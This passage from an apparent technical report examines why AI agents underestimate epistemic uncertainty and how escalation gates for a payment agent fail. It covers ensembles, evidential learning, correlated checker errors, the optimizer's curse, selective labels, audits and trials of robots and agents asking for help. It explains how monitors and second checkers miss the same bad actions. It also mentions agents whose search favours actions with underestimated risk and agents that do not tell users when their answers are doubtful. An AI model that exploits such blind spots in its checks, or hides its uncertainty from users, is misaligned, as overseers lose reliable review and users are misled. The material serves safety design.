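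The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters one last region and stays there. In that region each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. With two classes, the network turns the gap into a probability using

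1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

With two classes, a gap of 2 between their scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%. Ten times further out, the gap is roughly 20 and the probability is 99.9999998%. Confidence grows this way in almost every direction, as long as no two classes' scores have identical slopes in any region.

The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, as invoice amounts can in principle, unlike pixel values. An agent trained on invoices of up to $50,000 might therefore be most confident about one for $50 million.

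Hein and colleagues still found overconfidence on images, although less of it. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The network's average confidence in its chosen class was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82% on noise. When they multiplied the pixel values of random images beyond the valid range, the network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 8.

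They then trained the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including the nearby images on which it was most confident. This lowered its confidence to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things. Multiplying the pixel values of random images could still produce 99.9% confidence, at a median factor of 45. The training works best on inputs that look nothing like the training data, so it is less suited to catching a fraudulent invoice, which usually looks much like a real one.

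### Ensemble members that agree

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to single networks. An ensemble could still detect the problem, but only if its members' random starting points led them to give different answers with high confidence.

Young gives an example in which all the ensemble members agree, using a noisier version of the case with a hidden coin toss and two regions. The hidden toss decides whether the chance of heads in region 1 is 10% or 90%, and data from region 0 don't help determine which. If the ensemble sampled from the posterior, half its members would predict 10% and half would predict 90%. But ordinary training pushes every member towards 50%, because that is the best single forecast.

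In Young's experiment, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The estimate from an ensemble of eight small networks was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats at the end. It shrank because the networks had learned the task correctly. Checking their calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because in region 1 heads does come up half the time over many hidden tosses.

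*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar result on real data, using networks that make predictions about connected items. The ensemble members had different parameters but computed nearly the same function. Their predictions stayed similar even when the inputs shifted away from the training data and errors grew, and averaging them improved the log loss by less than 3%. On one dataset, a different kind of model with much more epistemic uncertainty made better probabilistic predictions.

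*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to deep ensembles, finding that they capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which appeared to be the larger part in its experiments. That still leaves the parts due to limited data and a wrong model, which matter most when the agent has hardly seen a type of payment.

Ensembles can also overestimate uncertainty. Young analyses linear models with more parameters than data points, where training leaves the parameters at their random starting values along some directions in parameter space. The ensemble's variance on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on how widely the designer spread those values. The variance is 100 times too high if the spread is ten times that of the correct prior, and 100 times too low if it is a tenth. Drawing the starting values from the correct prior and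 anchoring the training to them can correct this, but it requires someone to know the correct prior.

### Larger models, less disagreement

In theory, epistemic uncertainty should rise when there are fewer data or more parameters, because more explanations fit the data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that the usual estimates often do the opposite. They trained ensembles of ten image networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and estimated epistemic uncertainty on test images by mutual information. The estimate fell as data increased beyond about 1,000 training images, but below that it rose as data increased. With the smallest training sets, the estimate was about the same for test images the ensemble got wrong as for those it got right.

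They then varied both the amount of data and the size of a simpler network, using ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was low for large networks trained on few data, where they had expected it to peak. In this region, the "hole" in the paper's title, mutual information was worse than chance at telling familiar images from house numbers. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the estimate fell with more data, but it also fell with larger networks. The problem could not be detected from accuracy, since the larger networks were generally more accurate.

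One possible explanation, proposed in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024), is that a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than the predictions they combine. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, averages of nine independent predictions have a standard deviation of 1 point. Ensemble members that are averages will therefore disagree less with each other, even though the variation still exists inside each member.

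Kirsch first showed this with explicit averages. He divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to 2 groups of twelve, and treated each group's average as a single ensemble member. As the groups grew, mutual information on unfamiliar images fell and became slightly worse at detecting them. He then trained ensembles of ten ordinary networks on MNIST at several widths. Mutual information fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, it became slightly better at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones, so lower estimates aren't always less useful for ranking.

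The hidden variation can be partly recovered. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by selecting different subsets of its parameters, and their mutual information nearly matched that of a real ensemble of wide networks. But their total uncertainty was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's, and similar methods gave mixed results on large pretrained vision models. Kirsch says the results fit his explanation but don't prove it.

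Uncertainty is underestimated partly because ensembles are small. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that having few members limits how high mutual information can be when the predictions are confident. With two outcomes and a given average error rate, mutual information is highest when one member predicts a nonzero error rate and the rest predict zero. For an ensemble of five with an average of 1%, the maximum occurs with four members at 0% and one at 5%. The total uncertainty is then 0.081 bits and the aleatoric part is 0.057, which leaves 0.024 for mutual information. The payment agent's posterior for escrow deposits has a mean of 1% and a mutual information of 0.027 bits, so five members with that average can't reproduce it however much they disagree. Ten members could, since their maximum is 0.034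 bits.

Christensen and colleagues also confirmed the collapse in image networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest network, although detection of unfamiliar images improved. Adding members to an ensemble raised the epistemic share and improved detection. Small ensembles also underestimate epistemic uncertainty. When members' predictions are close together, M members show on average only (M − 1)/M of the true variation, so the estimate is 20% too low for five members. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) roughly corrects this.

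For language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a slower decline. They compared independently trained models, and closely related ones, across a wide range of sizes. For each tenfold increase in size, disagreement fell by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. They estimate that the invisible error fell by 32% to 53%, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of what the models didn't know. Unlike the measured fall in disagreement, this estimate depends on how unpredictable text is, which nobody knows exactly.

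The same models disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games, chemical structures and computer-checked proofs, in some cases several times as much. At the larger model sizes, disagreement was better than a single model's entropy at identifying where predictions were furthest from those of a stronger model. This is fairly encouraging for language models on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't show that disagreement rises as much as error does.

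The favorable results are mostly for ensembles whose models were trained separately from the start, which is very expensive. Cheaper ensembles lose most of the benefit. In smaller models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, ensemble members that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than independently trained ones. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when the members shared even more training and differed only in small add-on parameters. By these figures, that leaves only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. Adding a penalty for agreement increased disagreement, but mainly by making the individual models worse.

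### Networks trained to report their own uncertainty

Evidential learning needs no ensemble, but *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed why its usual training objectives don't produce the right distribution over the error rate.

Suppose the network outputs a distribution with mean m and variance v, and training penalises the squared error of a rate drawn from it. If y is 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a correct one, the average penalty is

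(y − m)² + v.

A smaller v lowers the penalty whatever the outcome. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network reports complete certainty, whether it was trained on ten payments or a million. The same is true of other common loss functions.

Designers usually prevent this by penalizing departures from a flat distribution, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the weight of the penalty. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with coin tosses, using a fairly flexible family of distributions. In the table, 0 bits means complete certainty about the coin's bias, and about 10 bits means every bias is equally likely. The last row gives the exact posterior from a flat prior for comparison.

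| Penalty weight | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 1,000 tosses | Coin with 5% heads, 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Exact posterior | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The right weight is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.1 for the biased one. After 1,000 tosses, using 0.1 for the fair coin gives a distribution less than half as wide as it should be, and using 0.5 for the biased coin gives one about twice as wide as it should be. No single weight would suit every type of payment an agent handles, because some types rarely go wrong and others often do. Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that if the weight is too low, the network's distribution shows no uncertainty at any sample size, and if it is too high, the distribution doesn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data.

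*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to predictions of numbers and counts, and concludes that the resulting measures are relative rather than absolute. Such a measure might still show that an escrow deposit is more uncertain than a regular invoice, but a value of 3 percentage points wouldn't mean what it means for a Beta posterior.

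In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen and Wornell (2024) examine the opposite error, in which the reported uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data. They argue that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which would explain why they sometimes work well in practice despite measuring uncertainty badly. They suggest including uncertainty about the model itself, but this brings back much of the extra computation that evidential learning was meant to avoid.

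## What goes wrong at the gate when uncertainty is underestimated, and what limits the damage?

An agent that treats escrow deposits as ordinary invoices estimates a loss of $100 and a spread of 0.3 percentage points for each one. Both are below their thresholds (λ = $150 and τ = 1 point), so the gate executes the deposit. If 5% of deposits go wrong, the company loses $50,000 on average over 100 deposits, whereas handing them all to a human would cost $15,000. The thresholds were reasonable, but one wrong assumption made both estimates too low.

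### Both triggers miss the same case

The second trigger is useful only if it catches bad actions that the first one misses. If each trigger misses 10% of bad actions and the misses are independent, the gate lets through 1% of bad actions. If the misses always coincide, it lets through 10%, the same as with one trigger.

The formula for two correlated steps of a task also covers the cases in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to pairs of AI models that check the same claims. For two 10% miss rates whose misses have correlation ρ, it becomes

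share missed by both = 1% + 9% × ρ.

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 lets through 3.7% of bad actions, almost four times as many as independence would.

Correlation is likely when one model supplies both numbers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) used standard formulas to split image classifiers' uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and found the two estimates so correlated that they hardly measured different things. This doesn't prove that the method is at fault, because, as *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out, even perfect estimates will correlate if the true quantities do. The danger for a gate is that both numbers will be too low on the same bad actions.

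Two different models can still be wrong on the same cases. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a random forest (a large group of decision trees) and a method that looks up similar past cases both graded the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. Each was wrong on just under 20% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The methods work very differently, but they used the same features and training data. A larger forest was slightly more accurate, but its errors were more correlated with the other method's, and the two disagreed less often.

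McDonnell and colleagues also tested a rule that takes the more severe grade whenever the two methods disagree. Of the dangerous errors that remained, those that graded a case as less severe than it was, 90.6% occurred when the methods agreed, so a gate that escalates on disagreement would have missed them. With plain averaging of the two methods, about 41% of the dangerous errors occurred under agreement, judging by the paper's numbers, and the same gate would have flagged the rest.

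Language models show the same pattern. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models' errors are more correlated when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent, so asking the same model twice is a weak check.

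### Searching for the lowest estimate

Many agents compare several ways of doing something and propose the one with the lowest estimated loss. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. An option is more likely to look best when chance has made its estimated loss too low.

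The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration by Smith and Winkler. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the true values differ. In a later correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

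The payment agent might be able to settle a bill through any of 20 intermediaries, each with a true expected loss of $200. The gate should then escalate whichever one the agent proposes. If the agent's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $40, the estimate for an intermediary picked in advance would fall below λ 11% of the time. The lowest of the 20 estimates would average $125 and fall below λ 89% of the time.

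Search also favours unfamiliar actions. If 19 of the estimates rest on plenty of data and have a standard deviation of $10, while one rests on little data and has a standard deviation of $100, only the last has a real chance (31%) of falling below $150. An accurate uncertainty estimate would stop that action at τ. But an agent that searches among the actions that pass τ will also tend to find those whose uncertainty it has underestimated.

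### No review, no correction

An agent can correct an underestimate if it learns the results of its actions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes settings where earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. For example, if a judge denies bail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

For the payment agent, assume that only reviewed payments get a reliable label, because a misdirected deposit can go unnoticed for months. Ten new types of payment each go wrong 2% of the time, so all ten should go to a reviewer. The agent estimates 1% for five of them and 3% for the other five. It sends the 3% group to reviewers, whose reports gradually bring those estimates down to 2%. It executes the 1% group without review, so it gets no reliable labels for those payments and keeps estimating 1%. Review therefore corrects only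 the overestimates. If the agent also counts unreviewed payments as correct because nobody has complained, the five underestimates will fall further.

Retraining on the available labels may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every case that the deployed model accepts has the same feature value and the same outcome, so the data can't correct the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this problem in court data by using differences in leniency between judges, since lenient judges' decisions reveal outcomes that strict judges' decisions would not. A company with only one gate can't make that comparison. If it tests a new gate on old records, those records will have gaps wherever the old gate didn't trigger a review. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty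 with records of human decisions.

### A good average with a bad minority

A threshold that meets its error target on held-out cases can still fail badly on a rare kind of case. Here the target is an error rate of at most 2%, and the gate executes everything:

| Kind of payment | Number | Error rate | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 1% | 99 |
| Rare | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.99% | 199 |

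The gate meets the target even though every rare payment is wrong. A sample of 1,000 held-out payments would contain only about ten rare ones, so the common payments largely determine which τ passes.

Improving the agent's estimates for common payments improves its average accuracy but not its estimates for rare ones. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyses a small predictor that decides which actions a larger system carries out. The paper's bound on total loss has one term for the predictor's ordinary errors and another for its blind spots, where the error can be any size. As the predictor becomes more accurate elsewhere, the blind-spot term comes to dominate the bound.

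### Minimum case counts

One safeguard is to have people review a fixed number of cases of each new type of action before the agent may take that type of action alone. This addresses missing feedback, because each type gets some reliable labels whatever the agent's estimates are.

Utah uses this approach in its trials of AI prescribing, including one in which Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the required rate of agreement with the AI is above 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, with a required agreement rate above 99%, and then check random monthly samples. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a newer pilot by Nolla Health, for acne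 treatments, which also has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.

This period saves no labour, and these counts still allow a fair amount of error. Four disagreements in 250 would pass Legion's first stage, but they are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. A kind of request that makes up 1% of the total has an 8% chance of not appearing in the first 250. Counting each kind separately is therefore better. Doctronic, another company in the Utah programme, does this by having physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

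These are rules, not test results. By April 2026, Utah's medical board had called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

### A separately built novelty check

A novelty check that doesn't share the loss model's assumptions is less likely to miss the same bad actions. If it reduced the correlation between misses from 0.6 to 0.2, the share of bad actions that get through the gate in the earlier example would fall from 6.4% to 2.8%. Such a check can also stop some of the unfamiliar actions that a search finds. The distance test by Plaut and colleagues is one example, but its guarantee holds only if the distance measure captures the differences that matter.

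Using a different model as a second checker is often not enough. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 language models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each checker mattered at least as much as the difference between the two.

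McDonnell and colleagues replaced one of their methods with a third. On the network data, the third method disagreed usefully with the remaining one and improved safety, but on hospital readmissions the two mostly agreed and the change didn't help. A check that uses different information seems more promising. For example, a register of bank accounts can reveal a problem that no model could detect from the invoice text.

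The main drawback is false alarms. McDonnell and colleagues added a rule that sends a case to an analyst if both methods classify it as harmless but their combined prediction is uncertain. The rule flagged 6.8% of cases and cut dangerous errors from 2.18% to 1.70%, assuming analysts always get flagged cases right. Analysts would review about 14 cases for each dangerous error they catch.

An organisation can look for shared errors without labels by asking two checkers about a statement and its opposite, such as "this account belongs to the supplier" and "this account does not belong to the supplier". If both checkers accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method exposed between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the checkers. It misses cases where both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one. The researchers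 also trained a detector for shared errors. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones, where detection matters most for a gate.

### Random audits of executed actions

Random audits supply the missing feedback on actions that the gate let through, in the form of labels. They can also reveal a rare kind of case that the average doesn't show. An audit happens after the payment, so it can prevent repeated mistakes but not the first one.

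If an audit costs as much as a handover, checking 2% of 10,000 payments costs $30,000. That would probably reveal an error among the rare payments in the table, because with 100 of them wrong, the chance of auditing at least one wrong payment is 87%. But if only 5 of 100 escrow deposits are wrong, the chance of catching at least one at the same audit rate is about 10%. Auditing half the escrow deposits raises that chance to 97% and costs $7,500.

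Auditing some kinds of payment more often than others distorts the company's estimate of its overall error rate unless it records each payment's chance of being audited and weights the result by 1 divided by that chance. An audited deposit with a 50% chance then counts as 2 payments, and an audited invoice with a 2% chance counts as 50.

The best production evidence comes from Pinterest. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides which posts need human review for low quality. People review the escalated posts by default, but the passed ones get labels mainly through audits. The deployed model passed 42% of the posts it handled, up from 20% with the previous system. Its estimated miss rate, which nobody could have calculated without audits, was slightly lower.

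Gao and colleagues also compared ways of retraining on the collected labels. In one test on a month of past data, a model that passed the lower-scoring half of posts would have missed 16% of the low-quality ones after retraining on a random sample, and 72% after retraining on its own known mistakes. These mistakes were a distorted sample because the gate had influenced which ones people found. The experiments support using audit data carefully, but they didn't compare a system with audits to one without.

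*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tested a similar remedy for audits that focus on suspicious cases. Its system reserves some labels for periodic checks and weights every label by its known chance of selection. With 100 labels, the system recovered within ten batches 64% to 80% of the time after recurring changes in the data.

### Priors that expect trouble

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to adjust each estimate towards a prior. Suppose the payment agent knows that intermediaries' true expected losses average $200, with a standard deviation of $30. Its own estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $40, so it should give them a weight of

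30² / (30² + 40²) = 0.36.

The lowest of the 20 estimates, $125, then becomes $200 − 0.36 × $75 = $173, and the gate escalates.

A wider prior makes the second trigger more likely to fire but weakens the correction to the first, so it doesn't always make escalation more likely. With a prior standard deviation of $120, the estimate gets a weight of 0.9 and becomes about $133, which is below λ, while the remaining uncertainty rises from $24 to $38.

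The same applies to escrow deposits, where what matters most is how much weight the prior gives to high error rates. After 50 clean deposits, three different priors give these results:

| Prior | Mean before any deposits | Expected loss after 50 clean deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | $17 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99), wider with the same mean | 1% | $2 |
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 50% | $192 |

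With the last prior, λ keeps stopping the deposits until reviewers have confirmed 65 in a row. If the true error rate is 1%, those 65 handovers cost $3,250 more than executing the deposits would.

The evidence for this safeguard is mathematical, and the correction is right if the prior and the size of the errors are right. An organisation with many comparable actions can estimate both from its records. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is based on this idea and appears in both Smith and Winkler and a parallel paper published a year later, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). For a completely new type of action, someone has to choose how sceptical the prior should be.

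### Error targets for each group

Setting a separate target for each kind of action addresses misplaced tuning. In the table above, rare payments would have immediately failed a 2% limit applied to them alone.

The difficulty is getting enough data. To show with 90% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 2%, the company needs 114 held-out cases with no errors. If the group makes up 1% of payments, collecting them takes about 11,400 payments. Until then, the gate has to escalate the whole group, at a cost of $17,100. Dividing payments into more groups makes each target more precise but leaves less data for each group.

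Two recent studies show why groups are worth checking separately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that Qwen3.5-9B ranged from slightly underconfident to 41 percentage points overconfident, depending on the type of case. In the runs Lin and colleagues studied, an overall average hid overconfidence that grew towards the end. Neither study tested whether separate thresholds reduce losses. A target also protects only the groups someone has defined.

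### Actions that always go to a person

For some classes of action, the organisation can ignore both estimates and always escalate. This protects against all four failures, because no underestimate can get these actions past the gate. Escalating every escrow deposit costs $15,000 per 100 deposits. That is $5,000 more than executing them if the true error rate is 1%, but $35,000 less if it is 5%.

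Utah's agreements contain such rules. Legion's AI can't prescribe controlled substances or change a dose, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* has similar exclusions. A list of drugs is enough to enforce these exclusions reliably. Legion's AI must also escalate if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, but this rule depends on the AI noticing them, so it can fail in the same way as an uncertainty estimate. The agreements don't include a test of how much harm the exclusions prevent.

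None of these safeguards detects a relevant factor that nobody recorded. If a fraudster has taken over a familiar escrow firm, the next deposit will pass a novelty check and belong to no special group. An auditor who compares it with the same documents will approve it. Human review can help only if the reviewer knows something that isn't in the file, perhaps from a phone call. Audits that wait for the final outcome may eventually show that deposits are failing more often than expected, but they won't show which deposit to stop.

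## What have trials of uncertainty-triggered escalation found?

Most of the support for a second trigger so far comes from proofs and worked examples. A direct trial would run three gates on the same cases, one using only λ, one using only τ and one using both, with each gate escalating equally often, and compare the losses. None of the trials below does all of this, though two robot experiments come closest. The others compare uncertainty triggers with random escalation or another rule of thumb, or have no gate at all.

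### Robots that hand over control

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying an expert's actions. A robot trained only on recorded demonstrations tends to drift into situations they don't cover. Several methods therefore let the robot act during training, with a gate that assigns control to the robot or the expert at each step.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the robot act only if it passes two tests. The doubt test measures how much an ensemble of neural networks disagrees about the next action, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty. The discrepancy test measures how far the ensemble's average action is from the expert's. This distance is not an expected loss, and computing it requires an action from the expert.

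The first comparison of the tests used a simulated pendulum that the robot had to balance upright, with thresholds set so that each test let the robot act in the same share of all possible states. The doubt test kept the robot close to states it had already seen, while the discrepancy test let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where it agreed with the expert by chance.

The second experiment used a simulated running robot, with five settings of each threshold. For the same drop in the joint score of robot and expert, the doubt test produced a better robot than the discrepancy test. Applying both tests raised the joint score, as expected when the expert acts more often, and slightly improved the robot's own learning in one of the five settings. The trial separated the uncertainty trigger from a measure of disagreement, not from a loss estimate. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses the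 two-threshold rule as its baseline.

Menda and colleagues assumed that experts keep well away from danger, so unfamiliar states are usually the dangerous ones. This assumption fails when every attempt at a task must go through a difficult step. For such steps, Hoque and colleagues added the risk trigger described earlier, alongside a novelty trigger that again uses ensemble disagreement. If all failures are equally bad, the estimated risk of failure is close to an expected loss, so their tests with one trigger removed come closest here to separating τ from λ.

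In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. A person taught one robot under each rule for 10,000 steps. The researchers then tested each robot 100 times alone and 20 times with a person available to take over. LazyDAgger, an earlier method from the same group, asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's.

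| Rule for asking | Human actions while teaching | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Handovers in those 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 4,153 | 73 | 20 | 27 |
| Novelty only | 936 | 49 | 18 | 30 |
| Risk only | 2,555 | 49 | 12 | 12 |
| LazyDAgger | 996 | 48 | 11 | 30 |
| Person decides when | 1,705 | 57 | 20 | 23 |

Removing either trigger cut the number of times the robot succeeded without human help from 73 to 49. Some of that drop may reflect less teaching rather than worse-timed requests for help, because the robot with both triggers received far more human actions than the robots with only one.

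The rows for novelty only and LazyDAgger make a fairer comparison. Those two robots received about the same amount of teaching, succeeded about half the time alone and handed over 30 times each. With help, the novelty-only robot succeeded 18 times and the LazyDAgger robot 11. If the two rules were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 3% of the time. This suggests that the novelty-only rule is better, but the evidence is weaker than the 3% figure implies because these two rows were chosen after the results were known.

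The novelty trigger also helped in a second simulated task, stacking one block on another. The robot trained with both triggers succeeded without help in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 31 for novelty only and 8 for risk only. The risk-only robot had received more than twice as many human actions as the novelty-only robot (1,922 against 841). Each rule had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these gaps mean little, but in both tasks the robot did better with an uncertainty trigger than with a risk trigger alone.

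### When asking at random works as well

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) included a baseline that asked for help at random moments, which Hoque and colleagues did not test. This baseline did surprisingly well.

One trial used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the reviewer and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help.

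The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's scores for its possible next actions, and an anomaly detector that examined either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared them at equal rates of asking for help. All of them did better than having no help, but asking at random clearly beat the five uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detector.

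The five measures failed because they led the agent to ask too late. It rarely asked when it reached the coin and mostly asked at the wall, after it had passed the coin and received no reward. If the payment agent behaved this way, it would ask about the escrow deposit after sending the money.

The researchers trained two gates directly on the test levels, which would be unrealistic in most applications. Both outperformed every other method and even the expert playing alone, which showed that a much better gate was possible. The gate given the raw image escalated to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The gate given only the agent's internal representation escalated less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to escalate near ledges.

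Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, because the agent could ignore it during training and still win. If so, no uncertainty measure computed from that representation could have detected that the coin had moved. Similarly, a payment agent trained on suppliers whose bank details never changed might learn to ignore account numbers, and its confidence would then not drop when one changed.

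*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and a robot arm that follows written instructions. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, an agent masters one set of tasks and then faces unfamiliar ones. At each step, it can hand control to a simulated expert for a fixed penalty, or take control back. The score is the reward minus the penalty for help, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

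One study compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help, across 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and even if all 23 were equally good, one could be expected to come first in three or more by chance. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple confidence scores did significantly better than an anomaly detector in 10 of the 19.

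In 10 environments, a gate trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the best practical method. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the rules being too simple, since one score with one threshold can't express a complicated policy for when to ask.

Neither study isolates τ from λ, because neither has a separate loss trigger. Several of the confidence scores measure total uncertainty about the next action, so their poor results are weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty in particular. In the robot experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, by contrast, asking at the most uncertain decision points beat asking equally often at random, perhaps because the uncertainty score was trained to predict the robot's distance from the expert's action.

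### Withholding a treatment recommendation

Medical records show how a patient did with a treatment or without it, but never both. If nearly all patients of a certain kind received the treatment, the records contain little evidence about how they would have done without it.

In *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) tested models that estimate how much each patient would benefit from treatment and withhold a recommendation when the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate is too high. They compared this rule with withholding recommendations at random and with the standard approach, which withholds a recommendation when the patient's propensity score is close to 0 or 1. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient like this one received the treatment.

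One test used images of handwritten digits to represent patients. Half the images were nines. Only one in nine of these received the treatment, but nines were so common that the data still included many treated examples. All the images of twos were treated, so the data included no untreated twos for comparison. With conventional cut-offs, the propensity rule correctly withheld recommendations for twos, but it also withheld some for nines, the group with the most evidence. It can therefore do worse than withholding at random. The uncertainty rule had a significantly lower error rate than either the propensity rule or random withholding.

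The researchers then tested the rules with six kinds of model on two standard benchmarks and a modified version of one of them. The uncertainty rule gave the most accurate estimates for the remaining patients in all 18 combinations. The gap was largest on the modified benchmark, which is based on an infant health programme. The researchers had removed the children of unmarried mothers from its training data but kept them in the test data. With half the recommendations withheld, the typical error in the estimated benefit ranged across models from 1.2 to 1.8 with the uncertainty rule, 2.0 to 2.7 with the propensity rule and 2.2 to 2.6 with random withholding.

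All the rules withheld the same number of recommendations, so the comparison isolates how well each rule ranks patients. But none of the rules ranked them by expected loss. In this trial, a recommendation is wrong if the estimated benefit has the wrong sign, so an expected-loss gate would use the size of the estimate as well as its spread.

Suppose one patient has an estimated benefit of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and another has an estimated benefit of 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The uncertainty rule withholds the first patient's recommendation before the second's, because its standard deviation is larger. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the treatment does harm is about 0.04% for the first patient and 25% for the second, so an expected-loss gate would withhold the second recommendation first. The trial therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty is a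 better guide than the propensity score, but not that it adds anything to a good loss estimate.

### Do language-model agents tell the user?

Many language-model agents have no separate gate, so the user learns about a doubtful answer only if the agent mentions it. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested how often agents do this. They selected questions that a model had confidently answered wrong from memory, then gave them to an agent that was built on that model and had tools such as web search, so it could find evidence that contradicted the model's original answer.

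The researchers measured whether the agent noticed a conflict or gap in its knowledge, whether it then made a new tool call and finished properly, and whether it told the user about any uncertainty when its final answer was wrong.

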